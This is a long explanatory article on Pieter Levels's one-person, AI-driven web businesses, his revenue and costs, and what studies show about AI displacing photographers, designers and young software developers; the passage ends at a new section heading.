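# Pieter Levels on AI replacing work and enabling one-person companies

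## Who is Pieter Levels, and how does he run businesses without employees?

Pieter Levels, known online as @levelsio, is a Dutch programmer and entrepreneur who owns a handful of profitable websites and runs them without an office. His businesses are one-person companies, meaning he owns and runs them without employees, though they may pay contractors and suppliers. He bootstrapped them, growing them from their own revenue without outside investors. He publishes what his sites earn, has sold AI services since 2022, and writes bluntly about which jobs AI will replace and how much one founder can now do with it.

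Levels publishes most of his opinions as short posts on X, formerly Twitter. He copies many of them to his own site, levels.io, where a search for a post's exact title usually finds the copy. These copies are safer sources than the aggregator pages and fan-written case studies that repeat his figures. According to his career summary on the site, *@levelsio (Pieter Levels)*, the archive held 828 posts by August 2026. Short posts leave little room for definitions or costs, and he has a commercial reason to write them. In *Product Hunt Radio*, a podcast interview from about 2019, he described his tweeting as partly marketing and partly telling his own story. His revenue figures therefore come from an interested party, though an unusually open one.

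### From twelve start-ups to AI photographs

In April 2013, after a panic attack at 26, Levels sold nearly everything he owned and flew one way to Bangkok. He had been living on advertising money from a YouTube music channel, but that income fell from about $2,000 a month to about $500. To get out of this situation, he set himself a public challenge, "12 startups in 12 months", to build and launch one small product every month. He tells this story in a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, published as *Transcript for Pieter Levels*. The first product, Play My Inbox, turned the music links in a user's email into a playlist. It had no payment button and earned nothing. Levels told Fridman that he thought tens of thousands of people had used it, but the title of his blog post from the time gives the figure as "over 2,000". The count may have grown after the post, but his round numbers from memory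 may be unreliable.

Nomad List, another of that year's launches, did make money. Levels needed cities with fast internet and rent of around $200 a month, so he opened a public spreadsheet, which strangers filled in, and then turned it into a website. Levels (2017) described it in *Nomad List Founder* as a guide to cities for travelling remote workers, with a paid membership for those who wanted to meet each other. The site is now called Nomads. Remote OK, a remote job board where employers pay to advertise, followed in 2015. In 2018 he published MAKE, a handbook on bootstrapping, which by his count has sold more than 30,000 copies.

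Levels ran his businesses alone years before ChatGPT. In the 2019 interview he said that people had been telling him for five years to hire, but that he had not hired anyone for product work. Ordinary scripts already handled refunds, emails to inactive users and much of the customer support. He said he stayed small because he liked making things, disliked authority and feared that a chief executive who stopped coding would become irrelevant, though he thought he would probably earn more with a team.

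Levels was already a solo founder when AI had its first large effect on his work, which was to give him new products to sell. In 2020 he had made IdeasAI, a generator of business ideas built on an OpenAI model, but the bigger change came with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download and run. Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new products, lists his first experiment with it, This House Does Not Exist, under 6 September 2022. It produced pictures of imaginary houses, and visitors soon tired of them. Levels noticed that the model was also good at interiors and made Interior AI, which redesigns a room from a photograph. He then made Avatar AI, which drew customers as characters such as medieval warriors, and in February 2023 Photo AI, which makes realistic photographs of a customer without a photographer.

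Levels made four products in about five months partly by reusing code. He told Fridman that Interior AI and Photo AI run on essentially the same code. But his speed did not protect him from competition. Levels recalled that Avatar AI took in about $150,000 in a week. Then the company behind Lensa, a photo app that already had a large audience, added the same feature and made some $30 million, by his estimate.

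### The working method

Levels starts with an annoyance in daily life and asks whether he can fix it with code. He then gives himself about two weeks to build something that works well enough to sell. With AI, he started with the technology instead, an approach he calls risky because most inventions made without a problem in mind never turn out to solve one.

Much of the skill in running a business alone lies in leaving things out. Photo AI had no proper login at first. Customers paid and received a private link, which was less safe than a password, and Levels added a Google login a year later. Avatar AI started as a single web page with a payment link from Stripe, a card payment processor, and a form for uploading pictures. For the first few hundred customers, Levels downloaded the pictures himself, trained a model on each face, generated the portraits and sent them from his personal email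 address. He wrote software to handle the orders only when he could no longer keep up with them.

Levels charges from the first day because payments show real demand better than free sign-ups do. In his experience, free users rarely start paying and often abuse the service. He advises solo founders to earn at least $30 a month from each customer, because a thousand customers are hard to find and at that price they bring in $30,000 a month. He relies on X, Reddit and TikTok for publicity and largely avoids buying ads.

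Most ideas fail this test, and he moves on. Fridman credited him with more than 40 start-ups, but the revenue breakdown Levels posted in June 2026 lists only five products. He made an exception for Hoodmaps, where people colour in the tourist, rich and hipster parts of their city. It has never earned any money and once brought him a $20,000 bill from its map supplier, but he kept it because he likes it.

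Levels builds his sites with old, simple tools. He writes in PHP, a language used for websites since the 1990s, and jQuery, an ageing library for making pages respond to clicks. He stores data in SQLite, which keeps a database in a single file. He admits that he ended up with this setup by accident. These were the tools he knew, and "learn Node.js", a newer system, stayed on his to-do list until his sites were too busy for him to switch. The setup still suits a person working alone, because newer frameworks change often and someone has to keep up with the changes.

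Once a product sells, Levels automates the routine work with "cron jobs", which run scripts on his server at set intervals, such as every hour or every day. On Nomad List, for example, he automated the organising of meetups, for which another company might have hired a community manager. A member picks a city and a date, and the site shows how many other members will be in town. It then announces the event on Twitter and messages everyone nearby. About 30 meetups a month took place this way in 2024, without Levels organising any of them.

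### What AI took over, and whom he still pays

Ordinary scripts follow fixed rules, so until recently they could not judge whether a comment was a joke or an insult. By 2024 Levels was using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for this. It read the anonymous city reviews on Nomad List, rejected the offensive ones and sent him reports so that he could check. It also replaced the human moderators of a chat community of about 10,000 people, whom members had accused of bias. Levels told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the model was extremely accurate and even understood humour, but he gave no error rate. For Photo AI he used Google Vision, an image-recognition service, to check every picture for nudity before the customer saw it. At least one nude image got past it and reached a journalist.

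In 2024 Levels still said he looked things up every day on Google or ChatGPT and then built them. By 2026 he wrote that he had worked almost solely through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for almost a year. This is called vibe coding, which means making software by telling an AI in plain language what you want, with little or no hand-written code. 404 Media's *This Game Created by AI 'Vibe Coding' Makes $50,000 a Month* is about a browser flight simulator he made this way. He has also had Claude Code inspect the security of all his servers.

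Levels had automated much of his customer support by 2019, which makes it a weaker example of AI replacing labour. The clearest recent addition is a vibe-coded program that answers customers who dispute a card payment. He wrote that he used it to win his first big dispute in a decade.

That leaves him to decide what to build, set prices, handle promotion and negotiate with suppliers. He emails them to ask for discounts and says many grant 25% or 50%. He agreed with Fridman that being well known helps.

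Levels has also paid other people. In 2019 a friend in Britain, Daniel, looked after the server. When it went down, he got an alert, logged in and fixed it. *Photo AI by Pieter Levels* (2025), a case study by a user of the founders' forum Indie Hackers, mentions an AI developer whom Levels hired temporarily to set up the models. After a stranger's TikTok video brought Photo AI about $20,000 a month in extra sales, Levels paid around $4,000 for another video. None of these people was an employee, so the label "one-person company" holds, but Levels does not do everything himself.

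Levels's suppliers matter more to his business than his contractors do. He rents time on the specialised chips that image models need. When Avatar AI took off, he was charging customers $30 and paying another company $3 to train each model. That company, which could read his public revenue posts, raised its price to $20. This cut what he kept from each sale, before other costs, from $27 to $10. He had no alternative supplier until he persuaded Replicate, a smaller host for AI models, to offer the same service.

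### Revenue and investments

The breakdown of June 2026 gives these monthly figures:

| Source | What it sells | Revenue in a month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo AI | AI photographs of the customer | $100K | 41% |
| Remote OK | Advertisements for remote jobs | $44K | 18% |
| Vibe Jam | A contest for vibe-coded games | $39K | 16% |
| Interior AI | AI redesigns of rooms | $35K | 14% |
| levelsio.com and X | His own site, and payments from X | $14K | 6% |
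| Nomads | Memberships for travelling workers | $10K | 4% |
| Total | | $242K | |

Photo AI and Interior AI, the two services that sell AI images, together bring in $135K, or 56% of the total. Both are SaaS (software as a service), which customers subscribe to and use over the internet.

Multiplying the month's $242K in revenue by twelve gives an annualised figure of about $2.9 million, which is neither profit nor actual revenue for a full year. It probably overstates his yearly revenue, because Vibe Jam is a contest with yearly editions and is unlikely to earn $39K every month. Without Vibe Jam, the annualised figure falls to $2.4 million and the share from AI images rises to two thirds. Other sources of revenue have changed since June. Levels reported a record of about $25,000 from X in August, and later in the year he made Nomads free for everyone.

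Photo AI grew quickly and then shrank. According to the Indie Hackers compilation, which draws largely on Levels's own posts, its monthly revenue was $5.4K in its first week, $61.8K by July 2023, more than $100K by September 2024 and $132K to $138K in November 2025. The compilation's headline says he reached $132K in 18 months, but by the dates in the text it took 33. A blog, indieai.pages.dev, repeats self-reported figures from about March 2026 of $102K a month for Photo AI and $39K for Interior AI. The $100K Photo AI made in June is roughly a quarter less than it made the previous November. Some of the earlier figures count only recurring subscriptions, so the comparison is rough, but the decline is fairly clear. Interior AI has also fallen below the $40K to $50K a month that Levels mentioned to Fridman in 2024.

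His total monthly sales have followed a similar path. The host of The Bootstrapped Founder, a podcast for small software companies, introduced Levels in episode 262 as earning $250,000 a month. In 2024 Levels announced a record of $420,000, which he credited to publicity from the Fridman interview. His June 2026 sales were 42% below that record. AI tools for writing software improved enormously in those two years and he adopted them wholeheartedly, but they did not raise his sales, even if they increased his output.

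He has given less detail about his costs. He told Fridman that he keeps his margins very high by not hiring, and he has since cancelled most of his software subscriptions. Later in 2026 he wrote that his revenue and investment gains together had passed $10 million a year, with a profit margin of 94.5%. That margin includes investment gains, so it doesn't show how profitable his products are. It implies costs of about $550,000. If the products still brought in $2.9 million and accounted for all those costs, their margin would be about 81%, which would be excellent for any business.

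Levels said in June 2026 that his investments earned him more than his businesses did. If product revenue had stayed near its June level, about $7 million of the $10 million would be investment gains. He makes angel investments, which are early stakes in young companies, and runs an AI fund through levels.vc. He has also written that he bought more than $1 million of Google shares because he thought the company was winning in AI, and he has published a guide to buying funds that track American shares, bonds and commodities. Investment gains can reverse when markets fall, and they don't measure what one person can earn by running software. His investments also give him a stake in the success of the AI companies whose products he writes about.

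## Does AI let other founders do the same?

Levels argues for working alone with AI mostly by describing how he works. In *I've been coding almost solely on my VPS with Claude Code* (2026), he wrote that the agent "just keeps going all night while you sleep". Claude Code edits his live websites on a VPS (virtual private server), a rented computer in a data centre. By his count, it broke a site only twice in twelve months, for about ten seconds, though he thought a big company should test changes on a separate server first. In August 2026 he listed "AI as a tool for solo builders" among the recurring themes of his blog.

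His admirers make a broader claim than that, saying one person with AI can do the work of a team in almost any field. *Learning from Pieter Levels*, a fan's guide updated in December 2025, comes close to it, arguing that AI lets solo developers build products in fields they know nothing about. Levels himself gives much of the credit to other things. His *How to build a bootstrapped startup without funding*, a list of ten rules, doesn't mention AI. The rule on staff is "cron jobs > employees", and the rule on publicity is to build in public, because "your journey IS the marketing".

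### The flight simulator

Levels had no experience making games when he began fly.pieter.com on 22 February 2025. Microsoft's flight simulator was slow to load and update, and he wanted one that opened at once. Levels explains in *fly.pieter.com, my first vibecoded flight simulator* that he also wanted to see whether AI could make a game. He asked Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, for a 3D flying game that ran in the browser. According to Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding examples*, the first prototype took three hours, and models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic wrote about 90% of the code. 404 Media reported that the first version took 30 minutes. Levels then added a multiplayer mode where players could shoot at each other.

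The game was free, but players could buy an F-16 for $29.99 and companies paid to advertise in it. Indie Hackers' *Pieter Levels used AI to build a viral flight simulator* recounts that Elon Musk shared the game on X, and that within a week of the first line of code it was earning money and had survived an attack that flooded it with junk traffic. After 17 days Levels reported annualised revenue of $1 million, or about $83,000 a month.

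By May 2025 the game's revenue had fallen 86% from its peak, to $12,000 a month. The fan's guide gives about $5,000 a month for December. The guide is a weak source, since it also credits Photo AI with more than Levels reported at the time. But it is right that revenue kept falling, as the game does not appear in his revenue breakdown of June 2026. If sales fell steadily between these points, the game took in roughly $200,000 in 2025, about a fifth of the figure that made it famous.

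Levels had a game to sell because of AI, but the peak was probably due mostly to his audience. He already had what 404 Media called a "huge online following", and by June 2026 about 890,000 people followed him on X. Someone told him that posts about the game had drawn more than 100 million views, and advertisers were buying that attention.

Vibe Sail, a sailing simulator that Nicola Manzini began four days after Levels began his game, gives a rough comparison. Manzini, a solo founder who knew JavaScript, used the same editor and graphics library as Levels, and AI wrote about 85% of his code. In April 2025 Vibe Sail was making $8,000 a month, about a tenth of Levels's peak. By May, with the publicity gone, Levels's game was making only 50% more than Vibe Sail had in April.

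Levels's success had inspired even Vibe Sail. Indie Hackers noticed that makers of other AI games promoted them in the replies to his daily updates, and Niche Site Growth's *67k mo from an AI coded game* advised readers who wanted to join in to tag him. In *I launched Vibecode It Yourself*, the programmer Flavio Copes describes seeing an exchange under one of Levels's posts about free replacements for paid apps. In ten minutes he built a site that shows people which of their subscriptions they could replace with their own software. A man named Rob launched the same idea a day later and did better, which Copes attributed to Rob's more engaged audience.

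### His own doubts

In June 2026, Levels warned that AI coding can give people false confidence as they build things nobody will pay for. An agent produces working software so fast that a founder can feel productive for weeks without meeting a customer. His remedy is to judge a product by its revenue, as he did before AI.

In *Indie hackers build fancy AI factories but have no money or traffic*, Levels shared a friend's report from a meetup of indie hackers, or independent software founders. One man there had built a system in which agents took ideas from a list and produced the product, the web page that advertised it and the visitor statistics. The friend wrote of the people in the room that "almost none of them have money or traffic". ChatIQ, a customer-support chatbot by the London founder Sebastian Volkis, shows that a product can have many users and still earn little. Volkis had no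 coding experience when he started. He rebuilt the product with AI in 2024 and reached more than 11,000 users, but by May 2025 it earned $2,000 a month, or about 18 cents a user, down from $3,000 a month soon after its launch.

Levels's second warning that June was that software is becoming a commodity, a good that buyers treat as interchangeable, so sellers can compete only on price. In *Indie hackers may be the first type of developer to go extinct*, he had already relayed a version of this argument from Fireship, a YouTube programming channel. According to his summary, small founders could once charge for simple programs because coding was hard and expensive, but an AI subscription now costs about $20 a month. A customer who pays $29 a month for a small tool can have Claude Code make a better one in 20 minutes, and a founder who builds in public shows imitators his plans. Fireship expected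 founders with strong distribution, a known brand or their own data to survive.

Some customers have done this. The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes replacing a tool that displayed testimonials on the writer's website. He had paid for it for four years, logged in about once a year, and gave up on it when its billing page broke. GRID, a small startup, replaced larger products. According to *AI is eating SaaS*, it cancelled two subscriptions worth $32,000 a year, one for managing web content and one for customer data, and spent about two days building each replacement. The new tools have fewer features, but GRID didn't need the missing ones. Neither case includes the cost of maintaining the software for years, which is part of what a subscription pays for. Still, a small SaaS business can fail if a modest share of its customers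 do the same. Arvid Kahl, who hosts The Bootstrapped Founder, has said that small founders have lost their old advantage in speed and that customers are also tired of subscriptions.

In September 2026 Levels predicted that AI chat apps will absorb most services. Small firms already face copying by customers and rivals now that code is easy to write, but a chat app could remove the need to look for their products at all. Someone who already pays for ChatGPT or Gemini can upload a photograph and ask for a professional portrait or a redecorated living room. Photo AI and Interior AI, which sell those services, brought in 56% of Levels's revenue in June. Lensa had already done much the same to Avatar AI. Photo AI's decline since late 2025 fits the prediction, though ordinary competition from other photo services could also explain it. Remote OK is harder to copy because employers pay it to reach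 job-seekers, whom code alone doesn't supply, but it would suffer if people began asking a chat app to find them work.

### Cheaper software, bigger bills

Levels also said in June that he used to pay about 30 suppliers around $100 a month each, or $3,000 in all, and now pays three suppliers roughly $10K. He did not make clear whether that was the total or the price of each. If it is the total, his monthly bill has slightly more than tripled. If it is the price of each, the bill has risen tenfold, to $30,000. Both are possible, since the profit margin he published later in the year implies costs of about $550,000 a year, and the three suppliers would account for $120,000 or $360,000 of that.

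Levels cancelled most of his subscriptions and now pays a tenth as many companies, but he spends more in total. He concluded that money is concentrating in a few AI and technology companies. Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, replied that only writing code has become cheap. If Bradley is right, most of what a software company does still costs what it did, and small suppliers have better prospects than Levels's spending suggests.

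The story of Base44 partly supports Bradley's point and partly undercuts it. Maor Shlomo, who had earlier built a data company of more than 100 people, made this vibe-coding service alone in four months and launched it in February 2025. It took in nearly $1.5 million within a month, and in June the website company Wix bought it for $80 million. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Shlomo divided the work. AI agents sorted user feedback, looked for design faults, ran quality tests and wrote daily marketing posts, so AI helped with much more than coding. But Shlomo shut down his customer-support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself, and he set an alarm every two or three hours at night to check that the servers were running. He sold the company partly because he lacked the consumer marketing skills that Wix had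 spent years acquiring.

J.P. Eggers, who teaches entrepreneurship at New York University, found a similar limit when he had MBA students try to build startups with AI agents. The agents did individual tasks well, but nobody in the room had the specialist knowledge to judge the results. So Bradley's "only" is too strong, but he is right that the other parts of a business have not become cheaper as quickly.

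The AI bills of other small firms are evidence for Levels's side. 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees* reports that Swan AI, a four-person startup, spent $113,000 on AI in a single month, and that its chief executive boasted about it. That money might once have gone to salaries and a range of software vendors, but most of it now goes to one supplier. 404 Media argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were charging less than their services cost to run. If so, the supplier may not be making a profit, and the bills of one-person companies could rise further.

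New companies can still break into the market. Cursor, the editor Levels used for his game, passed $2 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The Weekender*. But in June SpaceX, a much larger company that also owns an AI business, announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion. The two men also disagree less than it seems. If code is cheap and customers are still expensive to find, the advantage goes to whoever already has customers, which includes the largest technology companies and, on a far smaller scale, Levels.

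### The one-person billion-dollar company

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year when a one-person company would first be worth a billion dollars. Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, quotes him as saying that this "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen". Levels's June revenue comes to $2.9 million over a year, so even at ten times that amount, his businesses would sell for only about 3% of a billion dollars.

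In 2026 several news outlets named Medvi as the winner, or nearly the winner, of Altman's bet. Matthew Gallagher started the company, which sells GLP-1 weight-loss drugs online, from his home in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. In its first year it reportedly had $401 million in sales, 250,000 customers and a net profit margin of 16.2%, which would be about $65 million in profit. Its sales were forecast to reach $1.8 billion in 2026, but Altman's bet was about what a company is worth.

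Gallagher doesn't work alone either. Medvi's only employees are Gallagher and his brother, but it also uses seven contractors. Outside firms supply the doctors, prescriptions, shipping and legal compliance, which make up most of the work in a business that sells medicine. AI handled the code, advertising and customer service, and the customer service chatbot reportedly invented prices and products. In 2024, Dan Sutera, a startup founder, told Confino that he would "put an asterisk" next to any one-person record that relied on contractors.

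The way Medvi won its customers is a more serious problem. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* collects reports that the company's marketing used AI to make fake doctors' profiles and before-and-after pictures of nonexistent patients. The US Food and Drug Administration sent Medvi a warning letter objecting, among other things, that it presented itself as the maker of the drugs and claimed without proof that they were equivalent to brand-name versions. If the reports are accurate, some of Medvi's sales came from deception and are poor evidence of what AI can do for an honest founder. 404 Media also noted the regulators' interest, but it mainly objected to the broader fashion for spending on AI instead of staff. Founders who boast about their AI bills rarely show that hiring people would not have been a better use of the money.

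Plenty of Fish, a dating website, made $10 million in profit in 2008 without any of these tools, when its founder, Markus Frind, was its only employee. That profit is more than three times Levels's annualised product revenue in June 2026, before costs. A popular consumer website could already run on very little labour, because serving one more visitor cost almost nothing. Frind hired people as the site grew, and he had about 75 employees when he sold it for $575 million in 2015.

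### What founders usually earn

Frind, Shlomo and Levels are known because they succeeded. Judging a method only by such people is survivorship bias. It makes the method look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out those who tried the same thing and failed. If a thousand founders follow Levels's rules and ten get rich, the ten give interviews, and their habits seem to explain their success even if the other 990 had the same habits. Levels is more candid than most, since he talks about his many failed products. The bias is worse on social media, where some of the visible successes are invented. For 404 Media's *How I Bought a Private Jet By Selling $10 Subscriptions*, a reporter posed as a rich founder on a private jet and made up his revenue by hitting random number keys.

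Figures for whole groups of companies avoid much of this, and they show a smaller change. A working paper from Harvard Business School and INSEAD, which PYMNTS summarises, found that AI startups have about 25% fewer employees than comparable firms (nine instead of twelve, for example), at similar valuations. They also employed more engineers and fewer managers, which is not what one would expect if they were saving mainly on programming. Carta, which keeps share records for startups, found that solo founders started 36.3% of new companies in the first half of 2025, up from 23.7% in 2019. These founders have no co-founder, but they may have many employees.

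The Bank of America Institute's figures come from applications to register new businesses in the United States. *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in January 2026, applications from businesses the Census Bureau considered likely to become employers were up 15.1% from a year earlier, while applications stating plans to hire were down 4.4%. It seems that more people were starting serious businesses, but fewer of them planned to hire. AI may be one reason, but a single month's figures can't separate its effect from that of high costs or a weak economy. The trend toward smaller new firms is also older than the technology. Eggers told Nolan that firms less than a year old had seven to nine people 15 or 20 years ago, and three or four by the early 2020s. He attributed part of the decline to contractors becoming easier to hire.

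The evidence is thinnest on income. The Census Bureau counted 29.8 million American businesses without employees in 2022, with combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion. That averages $57,000 each, before costs, and Levels's annualised revenue is about fifty times as much. The typical business probably takes in less than the average, because a few large earners pull it up. The count also includes drivers, freelancers and people with a sideline, and it predates the AI coding tools, so it is only a loose guide to what a solo software founder can expect. The four vibe-coded products that Indie Hackers picked as successes are a closer comparison. In spring 2025 they made between $2,000 and $12,000 a month, and the highest earner was Levels's own flight simulator.

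## Which jobs does he say AI will replace, and what has happened to them?

Levels has replaced the moderators of his own chat community with AI. In his clearest statement about other people's jobs, he wrote that AI had already destroyed much of the market for less senior programmers. His best-known remarks about photographers come from advertising, and he seems to have made no clear prediction about designers. In all three trades, the worry is job displacement, the loss of paid work or new hiring because a machine now does the task.

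### Photographers

A general image model can't draw a particular customer whose face it has never seen, so Photo AI fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, which means training the finished model a little further on a few new pictures. PetaPixel's *The ‘World’s First AI Photographer’ Undercuts Real Photographers* (2023) describes the service a few months after its launch. A customer uploaded 30 or more photographs, waited for the training to finish and then typed a description of the picture they wanted, such as a headshot, a passport-style photo or a maternity portrait. The training method, DreamBooth, ties the face to a made-up word, which the software can then add to each request.

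Levels said in his 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview that the hard part was choosing the training pictures. The model learns whatever stays the same across the pictures. If the customer wears a green shirt in all of them, it learns the shirt along with the face, so clothes, lighting and background need to vary. Levels at first cropped the pictures to the face. That improved the likeness but lost the customer's build, so he mixed full-length shots back in. To find the best settings, he gave random ones to about 10% of users and kept the settings that produced pictures people saved or downloaded more often.

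In June 2023 Levels advertised Photo AI as the "world's first AI photographer", a product that would "cut out the need for expensive photographers". He told PetaPixel that a real shoot costs $250 to $1,500 and yields 75 to 100 pictures. Photo AI's $29 monthly plan allowed 1,000 pictures, which he counted as ten shoots and therefore "100x to 500x cheaper". That comparison holds only for someone who wants ten shoots a month. A customer who needs one set of portraits would pay $29 instead of $250 to $1,500, which is roughly 9 to 52 times cheaper. The comparison was a sales pitch, and Levels seems never to have put a date or a number on the work photographers would lose.

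A portrait and fashion photographer who writes for Digital Camera World also received the advertisement by email. She replied in an article that every word of it had made her angry, because photography was her livelihood and someone was boasting that his software could do it without the expense. She called Photo AI "a crime against creatives" and argued that nothing can truly replace photographers, who understand light and know how to make people relax. Even if she is right about quality, she could lose income to clients who will accept a worse picture for $29.

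Other writers on photography have been less sympathetic. Monti's *There are no divine rights to earn a living as a photographer* discusses a similar quarrel over another company's AI headshot tool. Monti found photographers' short-term worries understandable but their complaints hard to follow. Fstoppers' *How AI Is Repricing a Photographer's Skills* argues that AI makes technical skill less valuable, and taste, style and relationships with people more valuable. It also argues that AI takes away the chance to become known through one lucky picture. If so, beginners have more to lose than established photographers.

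Photographers also object to how the models were trained. Digital Camera World pointed out that the pictures a customer uploads may be a photographer's work. The larger complaint is that Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of pictures from the web, mostly without their makers' permission. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the model, over this in 2023. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the London trial in 2025, so the court did not rule on it.

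Levels profits from Stable Diffusion, which he did not build. He told Fridman that Stability had raised hundreds of millions of dollars but failed to make money from the model, while people like him, who built small apps on it, benefited. By that account, much of the benefit went to people who had paid for neither the model nor the pictures used to train it. He also said the most realistic versions he tried came from people who had trained the model further on pornography, so he had to tell it to leave out nudity.

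Levels doesn't appear to have answered Digital Camera World. He came closest when Fridman remarked that photographers take themselves too seriously and think they need a lot of equipment. Levels replied, "Man, I know," and argued that good content matters more than good gear. He may be right about gear, but he didn't address lost income.

Levels thought in 2024 that he had trained Photo AI models of about 36,000 people. If each of them would otherwise have booked one photographer, Photo AI would have replaced about 36,000 shoots worldwide in nearly two years. The real number is probably much lower, because he also promoted the service for Tinder profiles and for trying on clothes, and few people hire a photographer for those. Photographers probably have more to fear from Lensa and the chat apps than from Levels, because those apps reach far more people.

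### Designers

Interior AI's customers upload a photograph of a room and pick a style, and the model redraws the room to match. An estate agent can use it to furnish an empty flat for a listing. It can also replace the early picture an interior designer might draw to show a client what is possible. Someone still has to measure the room, find a real sofa that fits the budget, and deal with the builders. People would still have to do this work even if chat apps took over Interior AI's business, as Levels's forecast of September 2026 implies they will.

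In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) examined job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and found that demand for designers was at a record low in November. Demand for engineers had stalled, and product managers, who decide what a company should build, seemed to be doing best. These designers mostly work on apps and websites, so the figures are a poor guide to interior design. Openings can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, this order is what one would expect if AI had made designs cheaper to produce without making it easier to decide which products are worth designing.

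Small companies' websites are a more direct case of customers doing the work themselves. *Small business owners are ditching web developers for AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 53% of small business owners now make their own sites with AI, and that AI website builders saved them an average of $850. When an owner would otherwise have hired a freelancer, the freelancer loses that $850. Postings for freelance work in WordPress, HTML and PHP (the language Levels uses) fell by more than half. These figures seem to come from Bluehost, which sells web hosting and an AI website builder and so has a reason to publicise them.

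### Software developers

Levels had made his strongest claim about jobs by September 2025. *The role of junior developers in the world of LLMs*, a blog post by a long-time developer of the database RavenDB, quotes him as saying that programmers who deny AI's effect on their job market are "100% coping". He wrote that AI had already "wiped out the low to mid-tier" of that market because a company's existing engineers can give the same work to AI. This claim is about the past, so it is easier to check than a forecast.

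The RavenDB developer disagreed, and had just hired a junior developer, a mid-level developer and an intern within a month. AI had changed the work he could give them. An intern would once have copied a bug fix into an older version of the program or made a dialog box work on a phone. This one, a talented high-school student, was building features such as a whole management dashboard or a notification system, which four years earlier would have been a mid-level developer's job, though he still needed guidance with the last steps. This shows that beginners can be worth hiring, but it also partly supports Levels, because a company whose intern can do much of a mid-level developer's work may decide it needs fewer mid-level developers.

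In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement across the economy. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

That 19% is the gap between young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost a job. The economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were about 89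 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others by June 2026, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they dismiss more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this is because AI is good at reproducing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Young people have lost ground in occupations that depend on such knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that depend on knowledge people pick up through practice.

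The economists do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which weakens one of the main rival explanations. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. The gap also remains when the economists leave out technology companies and computer occupations, which makes it harder to blame a slump in the technology industry but also means that the 19% does not measure what happened to programmers in particular.

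Programmers as a whole, counting all ages, have not been "wiped out" in the United States. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, put the number of software developers there at a record 2.5 million in February, over 400,000 (about a fifth) more than when ChatGPT came out. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly, to $148,000 a year.

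*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, found that employment in occupations that involve a lot of programming kept growing after ChatGPT appeared, but much more slowly than before. A slowdown in the industries that employ coders did not explain the change, so something seems to have affected coding itself. AI is an obvious possible cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

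In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) think there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it is sufficiently capable. They divide a programmer's work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and argue that AI speeds up only the building. They also distrust companies that attribute job cuts to AI, as the payments company Block did when it announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026. They call this "AI washing". They accept that individual programmers' careers may be unstable even if overall demand for programmers is healthy.

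Workers rarely report losing a job to AI. For *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, Dixon (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Some 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Everyone surveyed had a job, so the results leave out people who lost work to AI and had not found another job.

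Workers may not know the real reason for their layoffs either. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* describes a Gallup survey in which only 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason. Another 15% named restructuring or downsizing, which could include decisions AI had influenced.

The fall in young workers' employment is compatible with the growing number of developers and the small number of reported job losses, because people leave the 22-to-25 age group by getting older. For example, a company might have 100 programmers, 20 of them aged 22 to 25. Every year five of those 20 turn 26 and the company hires five graduates. Then it adopts AI, cuts graduate hiring to four a year and starts hiring three experienced programmers a year. If nobody leaves, after four years it has 128 programmers, but only 16 of them are aged 22 to 25, a fall of 20%.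 The company has grown, and none of its staff has a lost job to report to Dixon, because the graduates it didn't hire never worked there.

Levels described roughly this process when he wrote that companies no longer hire people for work their engineers can give to AI. The evidence supports his claim about beginners, but not about the scale of the change or the middle tier, since experienced workers show no comparable gap. However, payroll records leave out freelancers. If the reported fall in postings for WordPress and PHP work is accurate, that part of the market comes closest to the collapse he described.

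### The people who write the web

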